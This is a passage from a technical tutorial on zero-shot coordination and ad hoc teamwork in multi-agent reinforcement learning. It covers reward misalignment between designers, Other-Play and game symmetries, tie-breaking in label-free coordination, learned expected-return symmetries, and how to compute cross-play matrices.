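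If each hunter's reward is the pair's total catch, the conflict disappears. Two stag hunters score 8, two hare hunters 6 and a mismatched pair 3. With the coin-tosser as a partner, hunting stag averages 5.5 and hunting hare 4.5. The same happens in any symmetric game with two options and a shared reward, because a mismatch gives the same reward whichever option an agent chose. With more options, the conflict can return. In the Cat and Dog game described earlier, signalling with the light can score 10, but removing the wall guarantees 5.

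People often solve such problems with *focal points*, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to their payoffs, such as a well-known meeting place. Focal points are much less useful when people's interests conflict. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) reports that people often coordinated on salient labels when payoffs were equal, but often failed to when payoffs differed even slightly. In the most extreme cases, a 2 per cent difference pushed coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

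Hiding the partner's payoffs doesn't seem to help players coordinate. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people claim discs on a table without communicating. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. In some games each player had one disc closer to them, which suggested an obvious division. When players knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, they coordinated no better than when they knew their interests conflicted, and perhaps worse. When nobody knew the exact values, they did better, but not as well as players who knew that all the payoffs were equal.

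If participants in a test with people slightly prefer one role or route, a low score may partly reflect that preference, even when the software awards both partners the same points.

### Teammates with goals of their own

Mirsky and colleagues use the term *mixed objectives* for teams whose members have individual goals as well as the common one. In one passage they require that these goals not conflict with the common task, but in another they exclude only goals that are purely adversarial to it. The Battle of the Sexes satisfies the looser condition because both players want to meet. It satisfies the stricter one only if wanting different concerts doesn't count as a conflict.

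Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) write in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* that most research on ad hoc teamwork also assumes one reward for the whole team. They studied what happens without that assumption. In one of their games, two agents move around a grid and can get a reward at a corner only if both go there. Each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, and the two may value different corners. An agent that goes to the centre tile alone gets 0.2.

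If the agents value no corner in common, the tested agent should head for the centre. An agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did so less than 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise went to a corner its partner had no reason to visit. Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose a method called GRILL, in which the agent first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded play, then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. In a harder game about collecting fruit, the GRILL agent chose worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time, but still cooperated too little when its partner wanted the same fruit.

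In games where agents have different rewards, an agent has to work out whether to cooperate at all. Tests with identical rewards don't measure this, so a good cross-play score on them is weak evidence that the agent will cope with people who have their own goals.

### When designers specify the game differently

Designers can agree on the goal and still choose different rewards, as with the two ways of scoring a third misplay in Hanabi. Suppose it is the last turn, the team has 20 points and two misplays, and a player holds a card that is 90 per cent likely to be playable. If a third misplay cancels the score, playing the card gives an expected score of 18.9, so the player should keep the 20 points by not playing it. If the team keeps its points after a third misplay, playing the card gives an expected 20.9, so the player should play it. Two well-trained agents with these different rewards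 can therefore disagree about the move even if they share the same conventions.

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more general form of this problem. Standard zero-shot coordination assumes that the game is *common knowledge*, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If agents are trained in simulation, designers who don't know each other must therefore all have exactly the same simulator. Anwar and colleagues consider this unrealistic outside games such as Hanabi and Overcooked.

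In this version, the true game $E$ comes from a known distribution of games. Each agent sees only its own inaccurate copy, $E_A$ or $E_B$, but knows how such errors arise. The agents then play the true game together and both receive its reward, so their interests remain identical.

To train such agents, Anwar and colleagues turn uncertainty about the game into uncertainty about the state. They define a larger game whose hidden state is $(s, E)$, the ordinary state together with the true game. Each agent's copy becomes part of what it observes. For two agents, the quantity to maximise is

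$$\mathbb{E}_{E,\,E_A,\,E_B}\left[J_E\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid E_A),\; \pi_B(\cdot \mid E_B)\big)\right],$$

where $J_E$ is the expected return in the true game. The larger game is itself common knowledge, so existing methods such as Other-Play can be applied to it unchanged.

One test game has three levers, whose true rewards vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If both agents pull the same lever, they receive its true reward, and otherwise they lose 2. Suppose the two best levers are worth 6 and 5. Agent A sees them as 6.2 and 4.9, while agent B sees them as 5.1 and 5.4. If each agent pulls the lever that looks best to it, they pull different levers and lose 2, although matching on either lever would have earned them at least 5.

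Self-play agents did well with their own partners and generally poorly with others. Agents trained for a fixed level of error coordinated well with partners whose copies were equally inaccurate. When one agent had a more accurate copy, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse one. Training across a range of error levels fixed this in a version of the game with 16 pulls, where each player could see the other's last choice. An agent with an exact copy and an agent with a very inaccurate one did about as well as two agents with exact copies. In the single-pull game, the wider training made little difference because the players had no chance to learn from each other.

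Both agents need to be trained across many error levels. Pairing one trained this way with one trained for a single level brought little improvement. Anwar and colleagues describe their investigation as preliminary. The errors in their lever games are random and average out to zero, so the results don't cover systematic errors, such as a designer always forgetting to include the cost of fuel.

In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), two agents exchange signals while acting in separate environments. They always receive the same reward, but neither knows the rule that determines it, and they observe almost nothing else in common. The problem isn't zero-shot, because the agents learn to coordinate by playing, but it shows that agents can share a reward without sharing a view of the task.

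Hayler and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and changed only the words that describe the game. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" in Cat and Dog with a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game immediately. Designers who use language models should therefore compare their descriptions of the game as well as their reward functions.

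### Finding a hidden difference in rewards

An evaluator can start by recording each player's reward separately during the test. If the two ever differ, the game doesn't have identical rewards. But this check covers only the game used for testing, and the agents may have learned from something else. The evaluator should also compare the full training rewards and look for these differences:

- Effort costs. Suppose a soup earns both cooks 20 points, but fetching the ingredients costs 6 points to whoever does it. The cook who fetches ends up with 14 and the other with 20, so each would rather wait. Charging the 6 points to both cooks removes the conflict.
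- Discounting. Two agents can receive the same reward at every step and still want different things if they discount later rewards differently. Offered 6 points now or 10 points in ten steps, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ values the later reward at 9.0 and waits. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values it at 3.5 and takes the 6.
- Ending rules. One simulator may stop after 400 steps and another after 1,000, or one may cancel the score after a failure, as in Hanabi.
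- Scaling and constants. Multiplying one agent's reward by ten doesn't change what it prefers. Adding a constant to every step is harmless only if all episodes have the same length, since otherwise it pays the agent to prolong the game or to end it early.
- Human preferences. Paying both partners from the joint score helps, but participants may still dislike a role or want to finish quickly, so it is worth asking them.

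Shaping bonuses need closer attention. These are extra points for useful intermediate steps, which designers add to speed up learning. A bonus of 3 for picking up a plate can teach a cook to pick up the same plate again and again. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this by giving each state a value $\Phi(s)$ and paying the agent for the change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If holding a plate is worth 3, the cook gains about 3 on picking it up and loses 3 on putting it down. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, these gains and losses cancel over the whole episode, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence that amount, so the bonus doesn't change how outcomes rank by total reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping of this form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each player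 has its own $\Phi$, and that any other form may change them in some games. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the same equilibrium with and without the bonus, so shaping can still affect which convention a run learns.

Preserving the equilibria isn't enough to show that rewards are aligned. For deterministic games, *ARMS* (2026) proves that two sets of rewards have the same equilibria if each agent, with the other agents' policies fixed, ranks every course of play in the same order under both. In both the Battle of the Sexes and a game that gives both players a reward of 1 for any match, a player whose partner always makes the same choice prefers to match it. The two matches are equilibria in both games, but only players in the Battle of the Sexes disagree over which to choose.

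A better check is to score a varied set of policy pairs, including some that fail, under both agents' training rewards. If the two rewards rank the pairs differently, the agents' interests conflict somewhere. The designers can then agree on one reward and retrain, or keep separate rewards, report both scores for each pair, and describe the problem as ad hoc teamwork with mixed objectives.

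## Setting what independent designers may agree on

A shared reward gives separate designers the same goal, but a cross-play score also depends on what else they share. If two designers run the same code with the same random seed in the same simulator, they get identical agents, which coordinate as well with each other as with their training partners, however odd their conventions are. If the designers share nothing, not even a general approach, an evaluator can learn little about either of them from a low score. Before pairing the agents, the evaluator therefore has to decide what the designers may agree on.

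### A shared learning rule without shared labels

Hu and colleagues let the designers agree on a learning rule. They also assume that the designers know exactly which game they face, an assumption that Anwar and colleagues drop. The designers don't share labels for the game's states, actions or observations, so one designer's lever 3 may be another's lever 7.

Removing labels also rules out focal points, because these depend on knowledge from outside the game. The designers can use only the game's structure, meaning where each action leads and what reward it earns. In the ten-lever game, this is enough to identify the one lever with a different reward.

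Most real designers share some labels. For example, everyone who builds a Hanabi bot knows which cards are red. Removing the labels is a way to stop designers from agreeing on conventions in advance, such as a red hint meaning "play your first card".

### What counts as a symmetry

Without labels, some options become impossible to tell apart. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. Formally, it is a set of one-to-one maps, written together as $\phi$, that satisfies

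$$\begin{aligned}
P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) &= P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}),\\
R(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) &= R(s, \mathbf{a}),\\
O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a}), i) &= O(o \mid s, \mathbf{a}, i)
\end{aligned}$$

for all states, actions and observations. Here $P$ is the probability of the next state, $R$ the reward, and $O$ the probability that agent $i$ observes $o$. Treutlein and colleagues add that the game must be as likely to start in $\phi(s)$ as in $s$.

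Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the room top to bottom and swapping "up" with "down" leaves the robot with the same problem. In the ten-lever game, the symmetries are the reshufflings of the nine equal levers that keep the odd lever in place. In Hanabi, they are the 120 ways to reorder the five colours. The card numbers can't trade places, because every stack has to run from 1 to 5.

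A symmetry also turns one policy into another:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

If $\pi$ responds to a red hint by playing the first card, and $\phi$ turns red into blue, then $\phi(\pi)$ responds to a blue hint by playing the first card. A team using $\phi(\pi)$ earns exactly as much as one using $\pi$, so self-play does not favor either policy, and separate runs can end with different ones.

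### How Other-Play works

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play, the rule that Hu and colleagues recommend to the designers, relabels the partner at random first:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries of the game, each equally likely.

In the ten-lever game, a pair that has settled on one of the nine equal levers scores only 0.11 on this objective, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9, and training leads the agents to choose it.

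To implement Other-Play, the training program draws a separate random symmetry for each agent at the start of every episode and keeps it until the episode ends. It uses the symmetry to translate what the agent observes, and translates the agent's actions back before they reach the game. In Hanabi, one agent may see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as green. When the first agent hints blue, the game carries out a hint about red. Nothing else in the training algorithm changes, so designers can add Other-Play to almost any self-play method. In Hanabi, it raised the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' basic agents from 2.52 to 15.32.

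An agent trained this way can't use a code that depends on a particular colour, because its partner may see a different one, but it can still use a code that treats all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which no stranger would guess. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* states more generally that the environment's symmetries bound the method's performance.

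The designers also have to specify the game's symmetries themselves. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi but hard in a game whose structure nobody has worked out. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding symmetries automatically is, in general, as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are identical except for the names of their nodes.

### The argument that no rule does better

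Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is a meta-equilibrium, meaning that neither designer gains by switching rules alone, and that it is the best one available.

The proof begins by showing that relabelling one agent is as good as relabelling both. Applying the same symmetry $\phi_1$ to both agents doesn't change their return, because it doesn't change the game. And if $\phi$ is a uniformly random symmetry, then $\phi$ followed by $\phi_1$ is uniformly random too. It follows that

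$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right].$$

The right-hand side is what two strangers can expect if both designers arrive at $\pi$ but each breaks the symmetries in their own way.

Hu and colleagues point out that a rule without access to labels can't make $\pi$ more likely than $\phi(\pi)$, so it must return every relabelled version with equal probability. Whatever rule the designers share, their reward will therefore equal the right-hand side for some $\pi$. Other-Play chooses the $\pi$ that makes it largest.

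The Other-Play objective works if there is only one best $\pi$, apart from relabelled versions of it. If there are two, two designers may each end up with a different one, and the objective never scores that pair. Treutlein and colleagues found this gap by making the "no labels" assumption precise.

### The label-free coordination game

In Treutlein and colleagues' *label-free coordination game*, the players are the designers and their strategies are learning rules. For a given game $D$, it proceeds as follows:

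1. Each designer receives a separate copy of $D$ with randomly shuffled labels. Even the numbering of the players may differ.
2. Each designer applies a learning rule to that copy, which returns a policy for every player.
3. The policies are translated back into the labels of $D$. Each designer keeps the agent for one position and discards the rest.
4. The remaining agents play $D$ together, and every designer receives their return.

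The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the single rule that earns the highest reward when every designer uses it. This is the earlier objective for zero-shot coordination, also averaged over the shuffled labels. The designers may share anything except the labels, since a rule can contain code, settings and fixed numbers.

An evaluator can get much the same effect without building shuffled copies. Treutlein and colleagues trained all their agents on one version of each game, then applied a random symmetry to each policy before pairing it. The rule "pull the first lever on the list that pays 1" scores a perfect 1 in an ordinary test of the ten-lever game, because every run uses the same list, but it scores 0.11 with random symmetries.

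Shuffling the players' numbers is a stricter condition than Hu and colleagues imposed. If the players are interchangeable, the designers can't agree that player 2 always gives way. Treutlein and colleagues extend Other-Play to this case and show that the best policy may then have to randomise. In their example, two players earn 1 if they choose different actions, lose 0.5 if both choose A, and lose 1 if both choose B. With fixed roles, they would take one action each. Without roles, they earn 1/8 on average if both choose A half the time, and 1/7 if both choose it 4/7 of the time. A training method that searches only deterministic policies would miss such a policy.

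### Two levers, two rounds

The *two-stage lever game* shows that Other-Play can fail when both designers use it. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. They gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

The levers are interchangeable at the start, so the players can only choose at random, and they match half the time. Each player's relabelling lasts for the whole episode, so after a match, "the lever we both pulled" and "the other one" each refer to the same lever for both players. They can then match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they did not match in the first round, they choose at random again and earn 0 on average in the second.

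A pair that repeats after a match can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = 0.5.$$

The first term covers a match in the first round and the second term a miss. A pair that switches after a match gets the same 0.5. When a player who repeats meets one who switches, they always miss in the second round if they matched in the first:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -0.5.$$

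No policy scores more than 0.5 under Other-Play. After a match, the players already earn the maximum. After a miss, interchangeable players must both stay with their own lever with the same probability $p$. They match only if one stays and the other moves, so their expected reward is

$$2p(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = -(2p-1)^2,$$

which is at most 0. (If the players could tell who was player 1, they could agree that player 2 always moves to player 1's lever after a miss. The expected return would then be 1.)

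"Repeat" and "switch" are therefore both optimal under Other-Play, and no relabelling turns one into the other. If a learning rule produces each half the time, its agents match in half the pairings and clash in the rest, so their average return is 0, the same as for two players who choose at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies with Other-Play. Of these, 51 per cent were of one kind and 49 per cent of the other, and the average cross-play return was −0.03.

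Whether such a tie exists depends on small details of the game. With three levers there is none. After a match, only repeating picks out a single lever, and after a miss both players can move to the one lever that nobody has pulled. With four levers there is a new tie. After a miss, the players can choose at random between the two levers already pulled or between the two untouched ones, and both options give the same chance of a match. A designer can't easily tell in advance whether a larger game contains ties like these. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that they may explain some of the shortfall that remained in Hanabi after Hu and colleagues added Other-Play. That shortfall could otherwise look like a failure of training.

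Using more symmetries doesn't necessarily help. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for choosing equilibria also ignores labels, but it can relabel the levers separately in each round, so players can't use a match in the first round to coordinate in the second. In a ten-lever version of the two-stage game, players following it would choose at random twice, for an expected −1.6. The best policy under Other-Play has an expected return of −0.7, because players repeat their choice after a match and choose between the two levers already pulled after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would avoid ties and still let players coordinate.

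### Breaking ties

The designers could fix this by agreeing on how to choose between optimal policies. A *tie-breaking function* gives each policy a number, and each designer keeps the Other-Play policy with the highest number. That number must always belong to a single policy, apart from relabelled versions of it, and when the labels change, it must belong to the corresponding policy. In the two-stage game, the function could give a higher number to the policy under which the players' actions are more strongly correlated, which is "repeat".

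Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination problem. Suppose both designers use some rule $\sigma$. Because their labels are shuffled, each agent is in effect drawn at random from policies that treat symmetric options alike. A single policy that randomises as it plays can reproduce the average result of these draws. Relabelling doesn't change how that policy behaves, so its return equals its Other-Play score. This can't exceed the maximum Other-Play score, which is 0.5 in the two-stage game. Tie-breaking reaches the maximum because both designers end up with the same policy, apart from labels.

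The best shared rule is also an equilibrium. Suppose one of two interchangeable designers could gain by switching alone to a rule $\sigma'$. Then both could agree to switch to $\sigma'$ independently, each with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about $2\varepsilon$, while the chance that both do is $\varepsilon^2$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ they would gain on average. This new shared rule would be better than the original, which contradicts the original being the best.

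For their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues built a tie-breaker from an untrained neural network. The designers agree on the seed that sets its random weights. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play and plays many episodes with each. The network assigns each episode a number, and the designer chooses the policy with the highest average. Before scoring an episode, the program renumbers its actions in order of appearance so that the labels don't affect the result. An episode becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 whether both players pull lever 1 twice or lever 2 twice. If both pull one lever and then both switch to another, it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1.

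The average cross-play return in the two-stage game rose from −0.03 to 0.14 when each designer chose between two policies, to 0.48 with four, and to the maximum of 0.50 with eight. A designer chooses wrongly only if every trained policy is of the kind that the network ranks lower, which happens about one time in 256 with eight policies.

Agreeing on a seed for the training itself wouldn't have the same effect, because different labels change the data the training algorithm receives. The same seed can therefore lead to "repeat" on one copy of the game and "switch" on another.

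### Why a provably optimal rule is still unsatisfactory

Treutlein and colleagues proved their rule optimal and then argued against accepting it as a solution to zero-shot coordination. The network's ranking has nothing to do with which policy makes sense. Of the 20 seeds they tried, only 4 ranked "repeat" above "switch", although they consider "repeat" more reasonable. Judging by these proportions, two designers who built the same tie-breaker but picked their seeds separately would agree 68 per cent of the time and average only 0.18. To average the full 0.5, they would have to share an arbitrary seed, which amounts to agreeing on a convention in advance.

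Their other objection is that sometimes no sensible tie-break exists. In the *asymmetric lever game*, the players spend two rounds trying to match on lever 1 or lever 2, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 otherwise. In a third round, only the first player's choice counts, and the team earns 1 if that player pulls lever 3. The third round makes the players distinguishable, so an optimal policy under Other-Play can designate one player to switch to the other's lever after a miss. This policy earns 2 on average, but the game provides no basis for choosing which player should switch.

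Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose at random after a miss, which earns an expected return of 1.5. No optimal rule for the label-free problem would learn this policy, because it earns less than 2. Its advantage is that every pair gets the same expected return. If two designers instead each guess which player should move, and otherwise play alike, they will agree half the time and also average 1.5, but each pair will earn either 2 or 1 depending on the guesses.

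Tie-breaking can still be reasonable if a central body can recommend one tie-breaking function to all designers, as a road authority might do for car makers. It can also work if all designers already tend to prefer the same kind of policy, such as simpler ones.

### Sharing ideas but not code

Under Treutlein and colleagues' revised rule, the designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on code, parameters or random seeds. Each designer then implements the ideas independently and trains an agent on a randomly chosen game. Because they don't know the game in advance and can't share arbitrary details, they have to rely on general principles of coordination.

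The three versions differ in what they let designers share:

| May the designers share … | Hu and colleagues | Label-free coordination game | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a general approach? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| labels? | No | No | No |
| code and parameters? | Not specified | Yes | No |
| random seeds? | Not specified | Yes | No |

The revised rule is closer to the original aim, but Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so they have no formal version of the rule. "Repeat what worked" is clearly an idea and the seed of a tie-breaking network is clearly a detail, but "prefer the policy with the more strongly correlated actions" is harder to classify. It sounds like an idea, yet two programmers could measure correlation differently and rank some policies in opposite orders.

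Ordinary training settings cause the same problem. Treutlein and colleagues gave their agents a large bonus for acting randomly, partly so that separate runs would learn fewer distinct policies, which made ties easier to break. Under the revised rule, two designers could presumably agree to encourage randomness but not to set the bonus at 0.5, and their agents' compatibility might depend on that number.

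*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) similarly states the goal as finding algorithms whose policies are compatible across different implementations, and in particular across seeds of one implementation. Testing across seeds is by far easier than testing across implementations, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* examines whether testing across seeds is sufficient. An evaluator who varies only the seeds should report that the agents shared their code and parameters, because the revised rule would not allow this sharing.

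### Learning a wider class of symmetries

Some incompatible conventions aren't related by any symmetry, so even a complete list of symmetries wouldn't protect against them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the Cat and Dog game in which a correct guess earns 10 for a cat and 11 for a dog. Switching the light on also earns 0.01, and removing the wall still carries a penalty of 5.

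Because the two animals are worth different amounts, swapping them changes the game. The game therefore has no symmetries, and Other-Play reduces to ordinary self-play. But separate runs can still produce opposite codes for the light. If the animals are equally likely, agents from different runs can expect roughly 0.25 when they rely on the light, while they would earn 5.5 by removing the wall.

An *expected return symmetry* only has to preserve the score of the best policies. It is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one:

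$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi_*\},$$

where $\Pi_*$ is the set of optimal self-play policies. All ordinary symmetries qualify. So does swapping "on" and "off" in the new Cat and Dog game, at least approximately, since the two codes earn almost the same. When Other-Play uses this swap, the agent also practises with partners who follow the opposite code, and removing the wall becomes the best choice.

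The definition covers only policies that sometimes explore, choosing each action with a probability that rises with its expected return. Without this condition, a relabelling could count as a symmetry even if it arbitrarily changed what the agents do in situations that good players never reach, because the score would stay the same.

Muglich and colleagues argue that the relabellings used in Other-Play should produce partners that differ in meaningful ways but still play well. With no relabelling, the agent meets only copies of its training partner, as in self-play. If every possible rearrangement of policies is allowed, most partners play badly and the agent learns to cope with random behaviour. Designers also can't choose relabellings to suit one game, because choosing a set that leaves one favourite policy unchanged, for example, would amount to agreeing on the policy itself.

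To find these symmetries, each agent's training program produces several self-play policies and freezes them. It then picks two actions to swap and trains a neural network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies keep scoring well. It repeats this for other pairs of actions, keeps the relabellings that best preserve the score, and uses them in Other-Play. The designers don't need to know any symmetries beforehand or how the game works internally.

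In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues tried 64 randomly chosen swaps for each agent and kept 11. They compared three groups of five agents:

| Training method | Score with own partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries more than doubled the cross-play score of ordinary Other-Play and barely lowered the agents' scores with their own partners. Using 11 relabellings worked better than using 120, so which conventions they covered clearly mattered more than how many there were.

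The result in Overcooked is much weaker. On one layout of *OvercookedV2*, the average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the agents' score with their own partners fell from 162 to 28. Muglich and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the two scores shrank, but it shrank mostly because agents did worse with their own partners. The new cross-play score is still less than a tenth of what a self-play team earns on that layout.

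All the agents in these tests came from the same code and settings, although each learned its own symmetries from its own random seeds. The results therefore show that designers don't have to share a list of symmetries, but they don't show that separately written programs would find compatible ones. The method also doesn't solve the two-stage lever game. Muglich and colleagues report that relabelling actions and observations can't turn "repeat" into "switch", so separate runs can still choose different ones.

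## Training separate populations and computing the cross-play score

After the evaluator decides what the designers may share, the test takes six steps. It compares separately trained *populations*. A population is the set of agents that one training run produces, and it may have only two agents. In most published tests, the runs use the same code and differ only in their *seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

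### The procedure in order

1. Write down the settings: the rules of the game, the number of runs, the number of games per pairing, and the lowest self-play score that counts as competent.
2. Train each population with a different seed, with no exchange of data and no practice between runs.
3. Score each population with its own members, and discard the runs that fall below the minimum.
4. Pair every remaining agent with every agent from the other runs, in both seats.
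5. Enter the average return of each pairing in a matrix, with one row and one column per run.
6. Compare the average of the diagonal with the average of all the other cells.

Training settings are chosen before the reported cross-play scores are computed because an evaluator who has seen those scores can raise them by choosing favorable settings. The best cross-play score from ten training settings, for example, is partly luck. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in Hanabi by choosing the best setting from one batch of runs and reporting scores from a new batch.

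The same applies to choosing which saved copy of an agent to test, since training programs usually save several. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests every method using the copy with the highest training return. A designer could pick that copy without seeing anyone else's agents, whereas picking the one with the best cross-play score would use information about the partners.

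The evaluator also has to decide how the agents choose actions during the test. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the agent can either sample an action using these probabilities or always take the most likely one. The two methods can produce very different scores, so the evaluator should state which one they used.

### Discarding incompetent runs

Agents that have learned almost nothing score about equally badly in self-play and cross-play, so the difference between the two scores alone can make them look compatible. Hu and colleagues found this in Hanabi while trying an alternative to Other-Play. They trained a sequence of agents, each as a best response to all the earlier ones, starting from an agent that moved at random. The first trained agents scored 1.04 out of 25 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play.

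A minimum self-play score removes such runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* applies one in Yōkai, where the maximum score is 20. The experiment covered 22 versions of the Other-Play code with eight seeds each, for 176 policies in all. The researchers dropped the 11 versions that averaged less than 5 in self-play. Because they applied the minimum to each version's average, a weak run could stay in if the other seven did well. A minimum for each run is stricter and suits a test with only one version of the code.

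Filtering runs by self-play score is fair because each designer can do it without access to the other designers' agents. But it changes what the cross-play score measures. If half the runs fail and are discarded, and the other half coordinate perfectly, the score describes the learning rule combined with the instruction "train again if the agent is bad". Published results should therefore include the number of discarded runs and, ideally, the score with those runs included.

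### The matrix and its averages

Suppose $m$ runs remain, and run $i$ has produced policies $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$ for the two seats. (Often one network plays both seats.) The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the average return when run $i$ supplies the first player and run $j$ the second:

$$M_{ij} = J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, the cross-play score is the average of the other cells, and the *self-play to cross-play gap* is the difference:

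$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} M_{ii}, \qquad \mathrm{XP} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{gap} = \mathrm{SP} - \mathrm{XP}.$$

Cross-play matrices are older than the term "zero-shot coordination". In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used them to measure how far agents had adapted to their particular training partners. They divided the gap between the self-play and cross-play scores by the self-play score to get a proportional loss. In a game of laser tag, where each player has its own reward, the loss was 34 per cent on one small map and 72 per cent on another. In a game that rewarded both players when both had reached their destinations, it was 2 per cent, presumably because the players hardly needed to coordinate. A proportion makes it easier to compare games with different scales,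 but it becomes meaningless when returns can be negative or close to zero, as in the Cat and Dog game.

Each pair of runs fills two cells, $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$, because the two seats may have different roles. In Cat and Dog, for example, only the first player sees the animal. The seat matters a little even in Hanabi, where both players have the same kinds of move. Fukushima and Puphal played 25 combinations of seeds for each pairing of two kinds of agent, with 200 games per combination, but kept each kind in the same seat throughout. In two pairings, the partners' reliance on convention seemed to differ by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. But when one kind of agent played with itself, the two seats differed by 1.4 points, so they could not tell whether the smaller differences came from the agents or from the seats.

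If a run produces more than two interchangeable agents, each cell can average all the pairings between two populations. Hu and colleagues did this for two populations of four Hanabi agents. Agents scored an average of about 23.5 with partners from their own population, but 19.97 or 20.16 with partners from the other, depending on which population took the first seat.

### Three seeds in the lever game

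The ten-lever game gives a matrix small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an evaluator trains three self-play runs. Runs 1 and 2 happen to settle on lever A, and run 3 settles on lever B, both of which are among the nine equal levers.

| First player | Second player from run 1 (A) | Second player from run 2 (A) | Second player from run 3 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From run 2 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
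| From run 3 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal averages 1. Two of the six remaining cells contain a 1, so the cross-play score is 2/6, or 0.33, which is 0.67 below the diagonal average. The true expected cross-play return is 1/9, or 0.11, so this test overstates it threefold even though the procedure was followed correctly.

A single test with three runs can't produce the expected cross-play score of 0.11, which is the average over repeated tests. With probability 0.69, the runs settle on three different levers and the score is 0. With probability 0.30, exactly two of them agree, as in the table, and the score is 0.33. About once in 81 tests, all three agree and the score is 1, which makes self-play look like a perfect method for cooperating with strangers.

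In this game, adding runs quickly makes the cross-play score more precise. The score's standard deviation, which is roughly its typical error, is 0.18 with three runs, 0.05 with ten, and 0.015 with thirty, the number Hu and colleagues used for their lever experiment. Playing more games with the same three agents wouldn't reduce the error, because they would pull the same levers every time.

### More than two players

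With $n$ players, a full cross-play team takes each member from a different run. Forkel and colleagues define the cross-play return of $n$ runs as the average over every way of assigning them to the seats:

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{p} J\big(\pi^1_{p(1)}, \dots, \pi^n_{p(n)}\big),$$

where $p$ goes through the $n!$ possible assignments. For two players, this is the average of $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$.

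Lanctot and colleagues define the off-diagonal average more loosely. With four players and five runs, their table has $5^4 = 625$ cells. The average leaves out only the five cells for teams that trained together and covers the other 620. Only 120 of those cells are for teams whose members come from four different runs. The other 500 are for teams with at least two agents from the same run, such as three from one run and one from another. These mixed teams are worth testing because one stranger joining an established team is the original problem of ad hoc teamwork, but their scores belong in a separate average. When the table is too large to fill, Lanctot and colleagues suggest scoring a random sample of its cells.

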